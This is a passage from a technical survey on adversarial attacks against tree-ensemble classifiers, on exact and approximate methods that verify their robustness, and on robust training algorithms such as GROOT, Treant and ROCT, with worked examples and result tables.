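Even one step is slow if done naively. An ensemble of 1,000 trees with 15 tests each has up to 15,000 thresholds to try, and running each changed input through all the trees, at four tests per tree, takes about 60 million comparisons. Their shortcut, symbolic prediction, follows every branch the input could reach if one feature changed. It records which feature has to change and to what range of values, and abandons a branch once a second feature would also have to change. Each tree produces a list of possible changes and their effects on its score, and adding up the effects across trees identifies the best change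 for the whole ensemble. The algorithm visits each node at most once per step, and was fast enough to generate more than 11 million altered digits during the training of the boosted trees.

The greedy search may change more features than necessary because it can miss pairs of features that have a large effect together but none separately.

#### Using only the model's answers

Some attacks estimate the gradient by making tiny changes to the input and measuring how the model's score changes. This rarely works on trees, because most tiny changes leave their scores the same. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, a 2026 comparison on cybersecurity data, one such attack, ZOO, barely fooled an XGBoost model. The same model was highly susceptible to Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps those that help.

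Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, found a way to follow a slope even when the model reveals only its answer. They measure how far the input has to travel in a direction $\theta$ before the answer changes:

$$g(\theta) = \min_{\lambda > 0} \lambda \quad \text{subject to} \quad f\!\left(x + \lambda \frac{\theta}{\|\theta\|}\right) \neq y_0 .$$

Because $g$ usually changes gradually as the direction turns, the attack can work like this:

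1. Choose a starting direction, for example towards an input from another class.
2. Move along it in small steps until the answer changes, then repeatedly halve the last interval to locate the boundary.
3. Turn the direction slightly at random and measure the distance again. The difference shows whether that turn helps. The attack averages 20 such measurements.
4. Turn towards shorter distances and repeat.

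On boosted trees trained to recognise all ten handwritten digits, the average L2 change was 0.611 after about 5,100 queries to the model, 0.558 after 11,900 and 0.551 after 32,200. On the particle collision data, it fell from 0.346 to 0.170 over a similar number of queries.

The digit results level off, which could mean that the attack had almost reached $r^*$ or that it was stuck at a larger change. Cheng and colleagues prove that their method converges if the boundary is smooth, but a tree ensemble's boundary is made of flat faces that meet at corners. Even on a smooth boundary, the attack could converge to a change that is smaller than those near it but not the smallest overall.

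A later version, *Sign-OPT* (2019), needs far fewer queries. After each turn, it uses one query to check whether the distance to the boundary has increased or decreased, rather than measuring the new distance. If the answer at the old distance is still correct in the new direction, the boundary must be further away. The search can still get stuck on a direction that is not the best one. In *BOSH*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2019) start from many directions and drop the unpromising ones early. They report better solutions with about a tenth of the queries that many independent random starts would use.

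#### Moving from leaf to leaf

Zhang and colleagues explain why these attacks get stuck on tree ensembles. In an example with three trees and two features, a better adversarial example lies just around a corner of the boundary. An attack that follows the boundary would first have to move further from the original input to reach it, so it stops. Their own attack uses the model's structure and can jump past the corner.

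The attack describes a point by the list of leaves it reaches, one per tree, called a leaf tuple. The boxes of these leaves overlap in a smaller box, and the ensemble classifies every point in that smaller box the same way. The search starts from an adversarial example that may be far from the original input. It then lists the tuples that differ from the current one in a single tree, discards those that the ensemble classifies correctly, and moves to the one whose box is closest to the original input. It stops when no such move brings it closer to that input.

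Each step needs to check only some of the trees, because changing one tree's leaf can't shorten the distance unless that leaf's box keeps the current point from moving closer to the original input. On the model that classifies the ten digits, this left an average of about 368 tuples to compare per step, and the search took about 159 steps. The full attack tries 20 random starting points and makes random changes at the end to try to escape a dead end.

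Moving an input to a different leaf in one tree can change several features at once, which explains much of the method's success. On the same digits, a simpler search that changed one feature at a time found changes with an average L2 size of 0.229, while a basic version of the leaf-tuple search averaged 0.108. A broader search, which also tried leaves that would force the input into different leaves in other trees, reached 0.081 but took about 23 times as long.

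Zhang and colleagues compared the full attack with several others on boosted trees. The table also includes Cube, an attack by Andriushchenko and Hein that randomly moves a few features to the edge of the permitted range and keeps the change if the score gets worse. The distances are average L∞ changes:

| Dataset | Sign-OPT | Cube | Leaf-tuple search | Exact $r^*$ | Time, leaf-tuple | Time, exact |
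|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.083 | 0.080 | 0.059 | 0.056 | 0.002 s | 0.08 s |
| Ten digits | 0.195 | 0.056 | 0.029 | 0.014 | 0.24 s | 375 s |
| Clothing | 0.155 | 0.038 | 0.028 | 0.013 | 0.37 s | 15 min |
| Web spam | 0.013 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.0008 | 0.05 s | 28 s |
| Forest cover | 0.047 | 0.036 | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.04 s | 10 min |
| Particle collisions | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.04 s | 52 min |

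The leaf-tuple search found smaller changes than the other two attacks on every dataset here. On the collision data, it was about 87,000 times faster than the exact method, and its changes were almost as small. On the two image tasks, however, its changes were about twice as large as necessary. These ratios are approximate because the exact averages for the four slowest datasets come from 50 inputs, while the attack averages come from 500. On random forests, the attack's average change was at most 17% larger than the exact method's.

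The leaf-tuple search, like the attack that Chen and colleagues ran on web spam, can understate the benefit of robust training. On the ten digits, robust training raised the search's estimate of the average smallest change tenfold, from 0.029 to about 0.29, while the exact average rose nineteenfold, from 0.014 to about 0.27.

When an attack fails, an exact search can show whether the model is robust or the attack is weak. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) used one on a random forest and an XGBoost model that detect network intrusions, with limits on how the attacker could alter the traffic. A query-only attack called SimBA had hardly any effect, and even at ε = 0.5 the forest detected 99.8% of the altered intrusions and XGBoost 99.3%. But SimBA tries only the two ends of each feature's permitted range, so it could miss a vulnerable interval between them. A search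 that used the trees' thresholds found little more, and the exact search, a MILP, confirmed that the models were robust to the permitted changes. This surprised the researchers because earlier attacks on tree ensembles had succeeded. The result doesn't carry over to attackers who can alter the traffic more freely.

### Attacking many inputs

To measure adversarial accuracy, researchers have to attack thousands of inputs to the same model, and most methods start from scratch for each one. Cascioli and colleagues noticed that much of this work is repetitive. They generated 10,000 adversarial examples for each of two models, one trained on digits and one on web spam, and counted how often each feature was changed. Fewer than 10% of the features were changed in more than 5% of the examples.

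They therefore begin with a few batches of 100 inputs, rank the features by how often the attacks change them, and, for the remaining inputs, search only the top-ranked features. They start with the top 5% of features. If this misses too many adversarial examples that a full search can find, they extend the search in stages to at most 40%.

Fixing the other features makes the trees smaller. If a person's age is fixed at 55, we know the result of every test on age, so we can remove those tests and the branches that the input can't reach. Any change that fools the smaller ensemble also fools the original, because the input reaches the same leaves in both. But if the search finds nothing, changing one of the fixed features could still produce an adversarial example.

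Cascioli and colleagues tested this with the exact MILP and with Veritas, a faster search that looks for the most confident wrong answer within a fixed budget. On ten datasets, searching only the smaller trees was 1.6 to 36 times faster than a full search. It missed an adversarial example for 6.4% of inputs on average, and for 11.8% in the worst case. These misses would inflate adversarial accuracy by about as many percentage points.

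Running a full search whenever the quick one fails or takes too long avoids the misses. The combination still finds any adversarial example that the full search could have found, but the speedup is smaller, from none to about sevenfold. Boosted trees needed the full search for about 8% of inputs and random forests for 22%. The quick search saves no time on robust inputs, because only a full search can establish that no adversarial example exists.

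## How can a tree ensemble be proved robust?

An exact search such as the MILP can prove that a model is robust at an input by finding the smallest change that moves the score across zero. But a proof only has to show that no change within ε does so, and an upper limit on the score can be enough for that. Several faster methods calculate a rough limit and then tighten it.

### Adding up each tree's worst leaf

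Suppose an ensemble correctly gives an input a negative score, and an attacker wants a positive one. The simplest method takes the trees one at a time. In each tree, it finds the leaves whose boxes lie within ε of the input and picks the one with the highest value. It then adds up these values. If $v_k(x)$ is the value that tree $k$ gives to input $x$, then

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \sum_k v_k(x+\delta) \;\le\; \sum_k \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} v_k(x+\delta) .$$

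The left side is the highest score the attacker can reach, and the right side is the bound. If the bound is negative, the ensemble is robust at this input. If it is positive, the ensemble may or may not be robust, because the bound can be far above the highest score the attacker can reach.

Take an input with $x_1 = 0.5$ and a budget of 0.15, so the attacker can choose any value from 0.35 to 0.65. The ensemble has three trees:

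- Tree 1 gives +1 if $x_1 > 0.6$ and −1 otherwise.
- Tree 2 gives +1 if $x_1 \le 0.4$ and −1 otherwise.
- Tree 3 always gives −0.5.

The attacker can reach the +1 leaf of tree 1 and the +1 leaf of tree 2, so the bound is 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the proof fails. But $x_1$ can't be above 0.6 and below 0.4 at once:

| Value of $x_1$ | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 to 0.4 | −1 | +1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
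| Above 0.4, up to 0.6 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| Above 0.6, up to 0.65 | +1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The highest possible score is −0.5, so the negative answer is safe. No value of $x_1$ gives a positive score, but the simple bound can't prove safety at any ε above 0.1.

The bound is loose because it doesn't require all the trees to receive the same changed input. With hundreds of trees, there are many more chances for contradictions like the one between trees 1 and 2.

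### Merging trees in small groups

Chen and colleagues remove many of these contradictions by checking which leaves a single input can reach together. They draw a graph whose points are the leaves within ε of the input. A line joins two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. A clique is a set of points that are all joined to one another. If a clique has one leaf from every tree, some permitted input reaches all of those leaves. In the example, no line joins the two +1 leaves, so no clique contains both.

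Checking pairs is enough to show that a set of leaf boxes share a common point, because a leaf box is one interval per feature. If every two boxes overlap, then on each feature the interval that starts last must start before any of the others ends, so all of them share the stretch just after that start. Checking pairs isn't enough for all shapes, since three circles can overlap in pairs without sharing a common point.

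In L∞, the permitted inputs also form a box, so the argument still applies. In L2 they form a ball, and the argument fails. Suppose reaching one leaf requires a change of 0.1 in one feature, and reaching another leaf requires a change of 0.1 in a different feature. An L2 budget of 0.12 allows either change alone, but making both takes an L2 change of about 0.14.

Listing every clique would give the exact maximum score, but a large ensemble can have far too many. Chen and colleagues therefore merge only a few trees at a time:

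1. Discard every leaf that is more than ε away from the input.
2. Divide the trees into groups of, say, four. In each group, list the combinations of leaves whose boxes overlap. Each combination has its own box, where the leaf boxes overlap, and its own value, the sum of the leaf values.
3. Treat each group as one large tree with these combinations as its leaves, and add up the highest value from each group.
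4. To tighten the bound, merge several groups into a larger one and repeat.

Merging trees 1 and 2 in the example gives a highest combined value of 0, and adding tree 3 gives −0.5, which proves the answer safe. If we had merged trees 1 and 3 instead, the bound would still be 1.5, because trees 1 and 2, which contradict each other, would be in separate groups. Merging all the trees gives the exact maximum, but we can stop earlier and still have a valid bound.

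By running the method ten times for each input and halving the interval each time, Chen and colleagues found a lower bound on $r^*$. They compared its average with the average exact $r^*$ for ordinary boosted trees:

| Dataset | Lower bound as a share of exact $r^*$ | Time per input, bound | Time per input, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten digits | 100% | 5.1 s | 6 min |
| Clothing | 86% | 11.8 s | 19 min |
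| Handwritten 2s and 6s | 81% | 0.6 s | 23 s |
| Forest cover | 79% | 3.4 s | 6 min |
| Particle collisions (HIGGS) | 79% | 1.29 s | 68 min |
| Web spam | 66% | 0.4 s | 47 s |

On the collision data, merging 300 trees once, in groups of four, gave a bound that was 79% of the exact value, about 3,000 times faster than the exact computation. The percentages for the four slowest datasets are approximate because the exact averages come from 50 inputs and the bounds from 500.

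A more obvious shortcut is to let the MILP's variables be fractions, which gives a lower bound, but this did much worse. On the collision data, the bound was only an eighth of the exact average, and computing it still took 50 minutes per input.

Chen and colleagues also tried a refinement that checks for overlaps between neighbouring groups. On the collision data, it raised the bound from 79% to 82% of the exact value but increased the time from 1.29 to 22 seconds, which is probably not worth it for most purposes.

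For the robustly trained model of all ten digits, the method proved 78% of test images safe at a budget of 0.2. It took 12.6 seconds per image, compared with about 10 minutes for the MILP. For 10,000 test images on one machine, that is a day and a half instead of ten weeks. The model misclassifies another 2% of the images without any attack, which leaves 20% undecided. An exact search could settle these cases without having to run on the rest.

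The method also works when the permitted range differs between features, as long as the permitted inputs form a box. For example, we can let one pixel take any value from 0 to 1 and fix all the others. If the prediction can't change, that pixel alone doesn't matter for this image. Chen and colleagues mapped the pixels this way and found that the ordinary model was very sensitive to certain single pixels, much more so than the robustly trained one.

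### Other ways to prove robustness

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver takes a list of logical and arithmetic conditions and either finds values that meet them all or proves that none exist. To verify an ensemble, we write down the conditions that the changed input lies within ε of the original, that each tree's tests lead to the leaf it reaches, and that the total score has the wrong sign. If no values meet these conditions, the ensemble is robust at that input. Einziger and colleagues (2019) used this method on gradient-boosted trees. SMT is convenient when the attacker has to obey logical rules, such as "if the connection uses this protocol, that field must be zero". A MILP is more natural for finding $r^*$, since it directly minimises the size of the change. Both methods can take exponential time.

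Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019), in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, describe a tool called VoTE that goes through all the combinations of leaves and discards those that no input can reach. In a small example with two trees, it discards one of four combinations. They hoped that, in practice, few enough combinations would remain for a computer to list them in a reasonable time. We can also use the list to check properties other than robustness, such as whether a model's output always stays within its valid range.

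Ranzato and Zanella's tool Silva (2020) uses abstract interpretation, which analyses a program on a whole set of inputs at once. *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* (2021) explains that Silva represents the permitted inputs as a box and finds the leaves that the box can reach in the first tree. It then attaches a copy of the second tree to each leaf, and so on, until the ensemble is one very large tree. The number of leaves can grow exponentially, so Silva uses several shortcuts. If it reaches its time limit, it returns every class that it hasn't yet ruled out, and the proof still succeeds if only the correct class is left.

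For L∞, a box represents the permitted inputs exactly, so Silva gives an exact answer if it finishes. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) reports that Silva was generally faster than VoTE in tests on handwritten digits with ensembles of up to 150 trees of depth 10. Silva is therefore a good choice for exact L∞ verification of a medium-sized ensemble.

*Certifying Decision Trees Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis* (2020) argues that L∞ describes real attackers poorly. Its method represents the attacker's possible changes and the tree's tests as a short computer program, then analyses that program. The method can handle a much wider range of attackers, but it can fail to prove that a robust ensemble is robust.

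Veritas, the search that Cascioli and colleagues used alongside the MILP, comes from *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos and colleagues, 2020). To find the highest score an attacker can reach, it chooses leaves one tree at a time. It estimates the best total for each partial choice by assuming that every remaining tree contributes its highest-valued leaf compatible with the leaves already chosen. It always extends the partial choice with the highest estimate.

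In the three-tree example, choosing the +1 leaf of tree 1 forces the −1 leaf of tree 2, so the total is −0.5. Choosing the −1 leaf of tree 1 allows the +1 leaf of tree 2, but the total is again −0.5. Checking both leaves of tree 1 is therefore enough to prove that the score can't become positive.

Veritas gives upper and lower limits on the highest score, which converge given enough time and memory. The lower limit comes from a combination of leaves, one from each tree, that a real input can reach. If the lower limit is positive, the attacker can succeed, and if the upper limit is negative, the model is robust. The clique bound gives only an upper limit until all the trees are merged, so Veritas is more useful when we also want to find adversarial examples.

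#### Averaging over noise

Randomised smoothing replaces the original classifier with a new one. To classify an input, the new model adds random noise to it many times, runs the original classifier on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. A small change to the input shifts the noisy copies only slightly, so it can't change the most common answer if that answer had a large enough lead. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, if the correct class comes up with probability $p > 0.5$, the new model is robust to every L2 change smaller than

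$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p) ,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.9$, the guarantee extends to 0.32.

We usually have to estimate $p$ from samples. Even if the classifier gets all 1,000 noisy copies right, we can be 99.9% confident only that $p$ is above about 0.993, which gives a guarantee of 0.62. If the true $p$ is 0.99999, knowing it exactly would give a guarantee of 1.07.

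*(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (2022) avoids sampling for ensembles of stumps. Each stump tests only one feature, so if the noise in each feature is independent, we can calculate the distribution of each feature's total contribution and combine these distributions to get $p$ exactly. The guarantee is then certain rather than highly probable, holds for larger perturbations, and takes orders of magnitude less time to compute. It can also cover simultaneous changes to numerical features and to categorical ones, such as a person's occupation.

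Smoothing is attractive because exact verification of stump ensembles is NP-complete for distances such as L1 and L2. However, the guarantee applies only to the smoothed model, not to the original. We would therefore have to use the smoothed model in practice, and its predictions may differ from the original's.

### Ensembles that are easy to verify

Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, avoid contradictions between trees by restricting how the ensemble is built. In their "large-spread" ensembles, thresholds that different trees use for the same feature must be more than 2ε apart. Thresholds within a single tree can be any distance apart.

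An attacker who can move a feature by up to ε in either direction can choose any value in a range of width 2ε. In a large-spread ensemble, this range can't include thresholds from two different trees, so changing one feature can affect at most one tree. Attacks on different trees therefore use different features, and an attacker can combine them without one undoing another. The three-tree example isn't large-spread because its thresholds, 0.4 and 0.6, are only 0.2 apart, and a budget of 0.15 requires a gap of more than 0.3.

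If the trees vote, verification is now easy:

1. For each tree, find the smallest change that gives it the wrong answer, by checking its leaf boxes.
2. Sort these changes by size.
3. Combine just enough of the smallest ones to produce a wrong majority, and check whether the total change is within ε.

Suppose there are five trees and ε is 0.1. The attacker needs three wrong votes, and the three trees that are easiest to fool require changes of 0.03, 0.05 and 0.06, each to a different feature. The combined change has size 0.06 in L∞, 0.084 in L2 and 0.14 in L1, so the attack succeeds in L∞ and L2 but not in L1. In an ordinary ensemble, this calculation could overestimate the change needed, because one change might fool several trees at once, or underestimate it, because two changes might conflict.

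The running time is roughly proportional to the size of the ensemble, and the method is exact for L0, L1, L2 and L∞. The restriction is very strict for L0, though, where no two trees can use the same feature because an L0 attacker can change a feature by any amount.

#### The cost in accuracy

Calzavara and colleagues first tried to build large-spread ensembles by removing trees from ordinary random forests. This didn't work because any two trees in their forests violated the large-spread condition. Important features appeared in many trees, often with the same thresholds. Their training algorithm starts with more trees than it needs, picks those that conflict least, and pushes conflicting thresholds apart by random amounts. Sometimes it can't resolve all the conflicts. Dividing the features among several groups of trees makes it more likely to succeed, but gives each tree fewer features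 to learn from.

These are the results for 101 trees at the largest budget they tried on each dataset, measured in L∞. Ranges appear where Silva, with a limit of one second per input, couldn't settle every case for the ordinary forest:

| Dataset | ε | Standard accuracy, ordinary | Standard accuracy, large-spread | Adversarial accuracy, ordinary | Adversarial accuracy, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
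| T-shirts and dresses | 0.015 | 96% | 92% | 50–52% | 89% |
| Handwritten 2s and 6s | 0.015 | 99% | 99% | 62–72% | 94% |
| Malware | 0.015 | 98% | 88% | 78% | 88% |
| Web spam | 0.0006 | 94% | 85% | 81% | 82% |

On the digits, the restriction made the forest much more robust with no measurable loss of accuracy. On web spam, it lowered standard accuracy by nine percentage points and raised adversarial accuracy by one, which is a poor tradeoff unless exact proofs are very valuable. Many web spam features are close to 0 for most pages, so the useful thresholds are close together there, and separating them harms the model a lot. The malware model lost nine points even at a budget of 0.005.

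The budgets are also much smaller than the 0.2 or 0.3 that researchers often use for digits. At a budget of 0.3, different trees' thresholds on the same pixel would have to be more than 0.6 apart, so at most two trees could use that pixel. We also have to choose the budget ε before training. The ensemble still meets the condition at smaller budgets, but a larger budget may require a new model.

The large-spread forest took much less time to verify. On the ordinary forest for 2s and 6s, Silva took about four hours to check the test images, with a limit of one minute per image, and left 190 of roughly 4,200 undecided. When Calzavara and colleagues raised the limit to ten minutes, 166 were still undecided. Their own tool decided every image for the large-spread forest in a total of 129 seconds, using less than a two-thousandth of the memory.

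#### Large-spread boosted trees

*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to models that add up scores. In L∞, the attacker can change every feature by up to ε, and no two trees require conflicting changes to the same feature, so the attacker can reach the worst leaf of every tree at once. Adding up the worst leaves, which gave a loose bound for the three trees, therefore gives the exact maximum here.

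In L0, L1 and L2, the attacker has to divide one budget among all the trees. Suppose an L0 attacker can change three features and has to raise the score by 1. Changing three features in tree A raises it by 0.9, changing two in tree B by 0.6 and changing one in tree C by 0.5. Tree A offers the largest single gain, but only B and C together raise the score enough, by 1.1. This is a version of the knapsack problem, where the goal is to pack the most valuable items without exceeding a weight limit. Calzavara and colleagues prove that verification is NP-hard for these distances, even with the large-spread restriction.

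In practice, a verifier can solve this quickly if the budget is a small whole number. It goes through the trees in turn and records the highest gain possible for each amount of budget used so far. This works well for L0, where the budget might be three changed features. For L1 and L2, the verifier must first round the distances. If it rounds the size of each change down and the budget up, it may raise a false alarm, but it won't miss an attack.

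Boosting also reduced the loss of accuracy. The training algorithm rules out thresholds too close to those in earlier trees as it builds each new one. On clothing, digits and web spam, the L∞ models were as accurate as ordinary boosted trees to the nearest percentage point, and the L0 and L1 models lost at most three points. Calzavara and colleagues suggest that boosting loses less accuracy because each tree is trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. They didn't repeat the malware test with boosting, though the restricted forest had lost the most accuracy there.

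The large-spread models were usually at least as robust as the ordinary ones. One exception was on the clothing dataset with an L1 budget of 0.15, where adversarial accuracy was 66% for the large-spread model and 72% for the ordinary one.

Verifying 500 inputs at the largest L∞ budget took 4 seconds each for clothing and web spam, while Silva took 57 and 36 minutes on ordinary ensembles of the same size. But on the digits, Silva was just as fast at two of the three budgets and much faster at the third. Ordinary ensembles can be easy to verify too, so it makes sense to try an existing verifier before accepting the restriction.

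### Which models take longest to verify?

In 2025, Gerlach and colleagues compared verification times for eight kinds of tree ensemble, using the same MILP method and solver for all. On each dataset, the slowest model took roughly 100 times as long as the fastest. Boosted trees were generally the fastest, and ordinary random forests took about ten times as long. This agrees with the experiments by Cascioli and colleagues, but not with those by Zhang and colleagues.

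Gerlach and colleagues tuned each kind of model separately, so the ensembles differed in depth and number of trees. Verification time grew very steeply with both, perhaps exponentially. They doubt that size explains the whole difference between forests and boosted trees, but they couldn't separate the effect of size from that of the training method. They also used only one solver, so the ranking might differ with Silva or the clique bound.

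Verification time was not proportional to training time. The two most efficient methods for training robust forests took seconds or less, but verifying the resulting models took 10 to 100 times as long as training them. Models trained with Andriushchenko and Hein's robust boosting were about ten times faster to verify than to train. Forests trained with a method called Treant were up to 1,000 times faster to verify than to train, but training one on the small ionosphere dataset took 48 minutes, compared with about half a second for one of the fast methods.

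These differences matter most when developers tune a model for robustness, since they have to verify every version they try. Gerlach and colleagues verified only a small sample of inputs during tuning, and suggest that a faster approximate method, such as the clique bound, could reduce the computation further. Large-spread ensembles are trained in a way designed to make verification fast, but Gerlach and colleagues didn't include them in their comparison and write that nobody had designed such a training method.

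## How are trees trained to be robust, and how well does it work?

Researchers have had more success making trees robust by changing how the training algorithm chooses its thresholds than by using adversarial training. Adversarial training, a common defence for neural networks, means attacking the model during training and training the model to classify the altered inputs correctly.

### Training on altered inputs

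Kantchelian and colleagues called their version of adversarial training "adversarial boosting". Before growing each new tree, they altered up to 28 pixels in each of the 11,876 training images of handwritten 2s and 6s, choosing the changes that hurt the current model most. They added the altered images to the training data with the correct labels, grew the next tree on this doubled set, then discarded the altered images. They repeated this for 1,000 rounds.

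The model became more robust to L0 perturbations but less robust to L1, L2 and L∞ ones, so training against one kind of perturbation can make a model more vulnerable to others.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the cause was the order of training. Altered images made late in training can influence only the trees that come after them. The early trees stay in the ensemble unchanged and may be its weak point. Neural networks don't have this problem, because training keeps adjusting the whole network.

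This can't be the whole explanation, because a similar procedure worked for Andriushchenko and Hein, whose model also kept its early trees. They used the same 2s and 6s, but trained with L∞ changes of up to 0.3, and adversarial accuracy in L∞ rose from 10.4% to 84.9%. The mismatch between the distances used in training and testing probably mattered more. Training against an attacker who can completely change 28 pixels favors models that rely on many pixels, but it doesn't favor thresholds far from the pixels' usual values, which robustness in L∞ requires.

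### Scoring a split by its worst outcome

Robust splitting, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019, doesn't need altered inputs. An attacker could push any training example within ε of a threshold to either side. Robust splitting assumes that the attacker does this in the most damaging way, and chooses the feature $j$ and threshold $t$ with the best worst-case score:

$$\max_{j,\,t} \;\; \min_{\text{changes within } \varepsilon} S(j, t) .$$

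In the ten-point example from Chen and colleagues, robust splitting selects a split that keeps 0.7 accuracy under attack instead of one whose accuracy falls from 0.8 to 0.

Most algorithms don't score splits by accuracy. A common choice is Gini impurity, which for a group with class shares $p_0$ and $p_1$ is

$$1 - p_0^2 - p_1^2 .$$

It is 0 if the group contains only one class and 0.5 if the classes are equally mixed. The score of a split is the average impurity of its two sides, weighted by their sizes, so a lower score is better. Suppose we have 10 legitimate and 10 malicious connections, and only the malicious ones can move:

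| Split | Left side (legitimate, malicious) | Right side (legitimate, malicious) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, no attack | 8, 1 | 2, 9 | 0.25 |
| A, worst attack | 8, 8 | 2, 2 | 0.50 |
| B, with or without attack | 7, 3 | 3, 7 | 0.42 |

Seven of the malicious connections on the right of split A are within ε of the threshold. If all seven cross it, each side is half legitimate and half malicious, so the split is useless. No connection is close to the threshold of split B. Robust splitting therefore chooses B, even though ordinary training chooses A.

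The attacker does the most damage by dividing both classes between the two sides of a split in the same proportions. Eight of the ten legitimate connections are on the left of split A, so the attacker wants eight of the ten malicious connections there too. Chen and colleagues prove that moving examples towards equal proportions makes a split less informative. Their algorithm for single trees searches for the attack that brings these proportions closest together.

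Boosted trees are harder, because each training example affects the score by a different amount, so counting the examples on each side isn't enough. With 100 examples near a threshold, there are $2^{100}$ ways to place them. Chen and colleagues check only four:

- every example stays where it is
- all the nearby examples go left
- all the nearby examples go right
- the nearby examples swap sides.

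They use the worst of these four scores. This is fast enough to build into XGBoost, but it can miss the worst attack. Suppose five legitimate connections lie far from the threshold on each side, and ten malicious ones lie just to the right of it. The malicious connections stay together in all four cases, which gives a Gini score of 0.33. An attacker who sent five to each side would raise it to 0.50.

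### GROOT and Treant

GROOT is an algorithm from Vos and Verwer (2020), in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, that replaces the four cases with a formula for the worst Gini score. Write $L_0$ and $R_0$ for the legitimate examples on the left and right, $L_1$ and $R_1$ for the malicious ones that can't cross the threshold, and $I_1$ for the malicious ones that can. If only malicious examples move, the attacker should put this many of the movable ones on the left:

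$$\frac{L_0(R_1 + I_1) - L_1 R_0}{L_0 + R_0} .$$

For split A, this is (8 × 9 − 1 × 2)/10 = 7. GROOT rounds the result if it isn't a whole number. If it is more than $I_1$ or less than zero, the attacker gets as close to it as possible. A similar formula covers the case where both classes can move. The calculation takes the same time however many examples are near the threshold, so training time grows roughly in proportion to $n \log n$ for $n$ examples, as it does for an ordinary tree. The single-tree algorithm from Chen and colleagues takes time proportional to $n^2$.

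GROOT also tries more thresholds. If a training example has the value 3.3 and ε is 0.2, it considers 3.1 and 3.5 as well as 3.3, because the attacker can move the example across a threshold only if the threshold lies between 3.1 and 3.5. After choosing a split, it sends each example down the branch where the attacker would put it, so the tests further down the tree are trained on the data that would reach them under attack.

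The user can set a separate limit for each feature and each direction, for example to let an attacker lengthen a connection but not shorten it. The user can also specify that only one class attacks, which makes sense for spam because people who send ordinary mail don't want a filter to block it. Another setting is the share of malicious examples near a threshold that move. If few attackers will disguise their inputs, the user can lower this share so that training puts more weight on ordinary accuracy.

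Treant, also published in 2020, is more flexible but much slower. The user describes the attacker with rules about which changes are possible and how much of a total budget each one uses. Treant then directly minimises the model's loss under attack, instead of using a score such as Gini impurity. It must run a numerical solver for each split and list all possible attacks in advance, and the number of attacks can grow exponentially with the number of rules.

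Vos and Verwer compared these methods on 14 datasets, using single trees with up to four levels of tests and an L∞ budget of 0.1. These figures average their results over all 14:

| Training method | Average adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56% |
| Four-case robust splitting | 75% |
| GROOT | 77% |
| Treant | 77% |

Most of the gain comes from considering the attacker at all, and replacing the four cases with an exact formula adds only about two points. The gain also varies widely between datasets. GROOT raised adversarial accuracy from 34% to 87% on a set of spam emails but made no difference on two other datasets. It was about 100 times faster than Treant on average and trained its trees in seconds.

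### Searching for the best whole tree

All these algorithms are greedy, meaning that they choose the best split at each step and never reconsider it. Suppose an input is malicious when exactly one of two features is above 0.5. Any single split leaves both sides about half malicious, so a greedy algorithm has no basis for choosing among them, although a tree with two levels of tests could separate the classes perfectly. In *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Vos and Verwer (2021) found that neither GROOT nor Treant could identify a useful split on data of this kind.

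ROCT instead chooses all of a tree's tests and leaf labels together. Robust training usually involves two nested problems: finding the worst attack on a model, and finding the model that suffers least from its worst attack. ROCT combines them for a single tree, because an attacker can fool the tree at an input exactly when some leaf within reach has the wrong label. It counts an error whenever an example can reach a wrong leaf, and looks for the tree with the fewest errors. Either a MILP solver or a solver for logic problems can do this.

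In the search, each training example has two yes-or-no variables at every test, for whether it can go left and whether it can go right. Both are "yes" for an example near the threshold, and the solver follows it down both branches.

Vos and Verwer gave each method 30 minutes per tree on eight datasets. Average adversarial accuracy ranged from 69.2% for the worst of eight methods to 73.5% for the best, a version of ROCT that started from a GROOT tree and improved it. The solver proved that it had found the best tree with two levels of tests on six datasets, but it usually ran out of time on deeper trees. GROOT's adversarial accuracy on the training data was usually within 5% of these proven optima, and at worst about 13% below. ROCT is therefore useful mainly for small trees and small datasets, and for checking that greedy methods come close to the optimum.

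Ranzato and Zanella (2021), whom Calzavara and colleagues cite, instead used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines candidate solutions and keeps the best.

The ROCT paper also gives a way to calculate the highest adversarial accuracy that any classifier could reach on a set of examples. Suppose 100 examples contain 12 non-overlapping pairs, each made up of two examples from different classes that an attacker could turn into the same input. Any classifier gives that input a single label, so it must fail on at least one example from each pair, and its adversarial accuracy can't be above 88%. An algorithm that finds the largest possible number of such pairs gives the tightest limit of this kind.

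This limit casts doubt on one explanation in the GROOT paper. On blood donor data, ordinary trees had the same adversarial accuracy as robust ones, 76.9%. Vos and Verwer first suggested that the examples were far enough apart on useful features for the attack not to matter. But they later calculated that no classifier can do better on this data, at a budget of 0.1, than one that always predicts the majority class. The ordinary trees may have looked robust because robust training could not improve on them in this test.

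### Boosting against the worst case

Robust splitting judges each new split on its own, without asking what the same altered input would do to the other trees. Andriushchenko and Hein measure the worst-case loss of the whole ensemble instead. If $F(x)$ is the ensemble's score and $y$ is the correct class, coded as +1 or −1, then $yF(x)$ is positive when the answer is right. The loss is

$$e^{-yF(x)} ,$$

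which is close to zero for a confident right answer and grows quickly for a confident wrong one. The attacker therefore tries to make $yF(x)$ as low as possible.

#### Stumps

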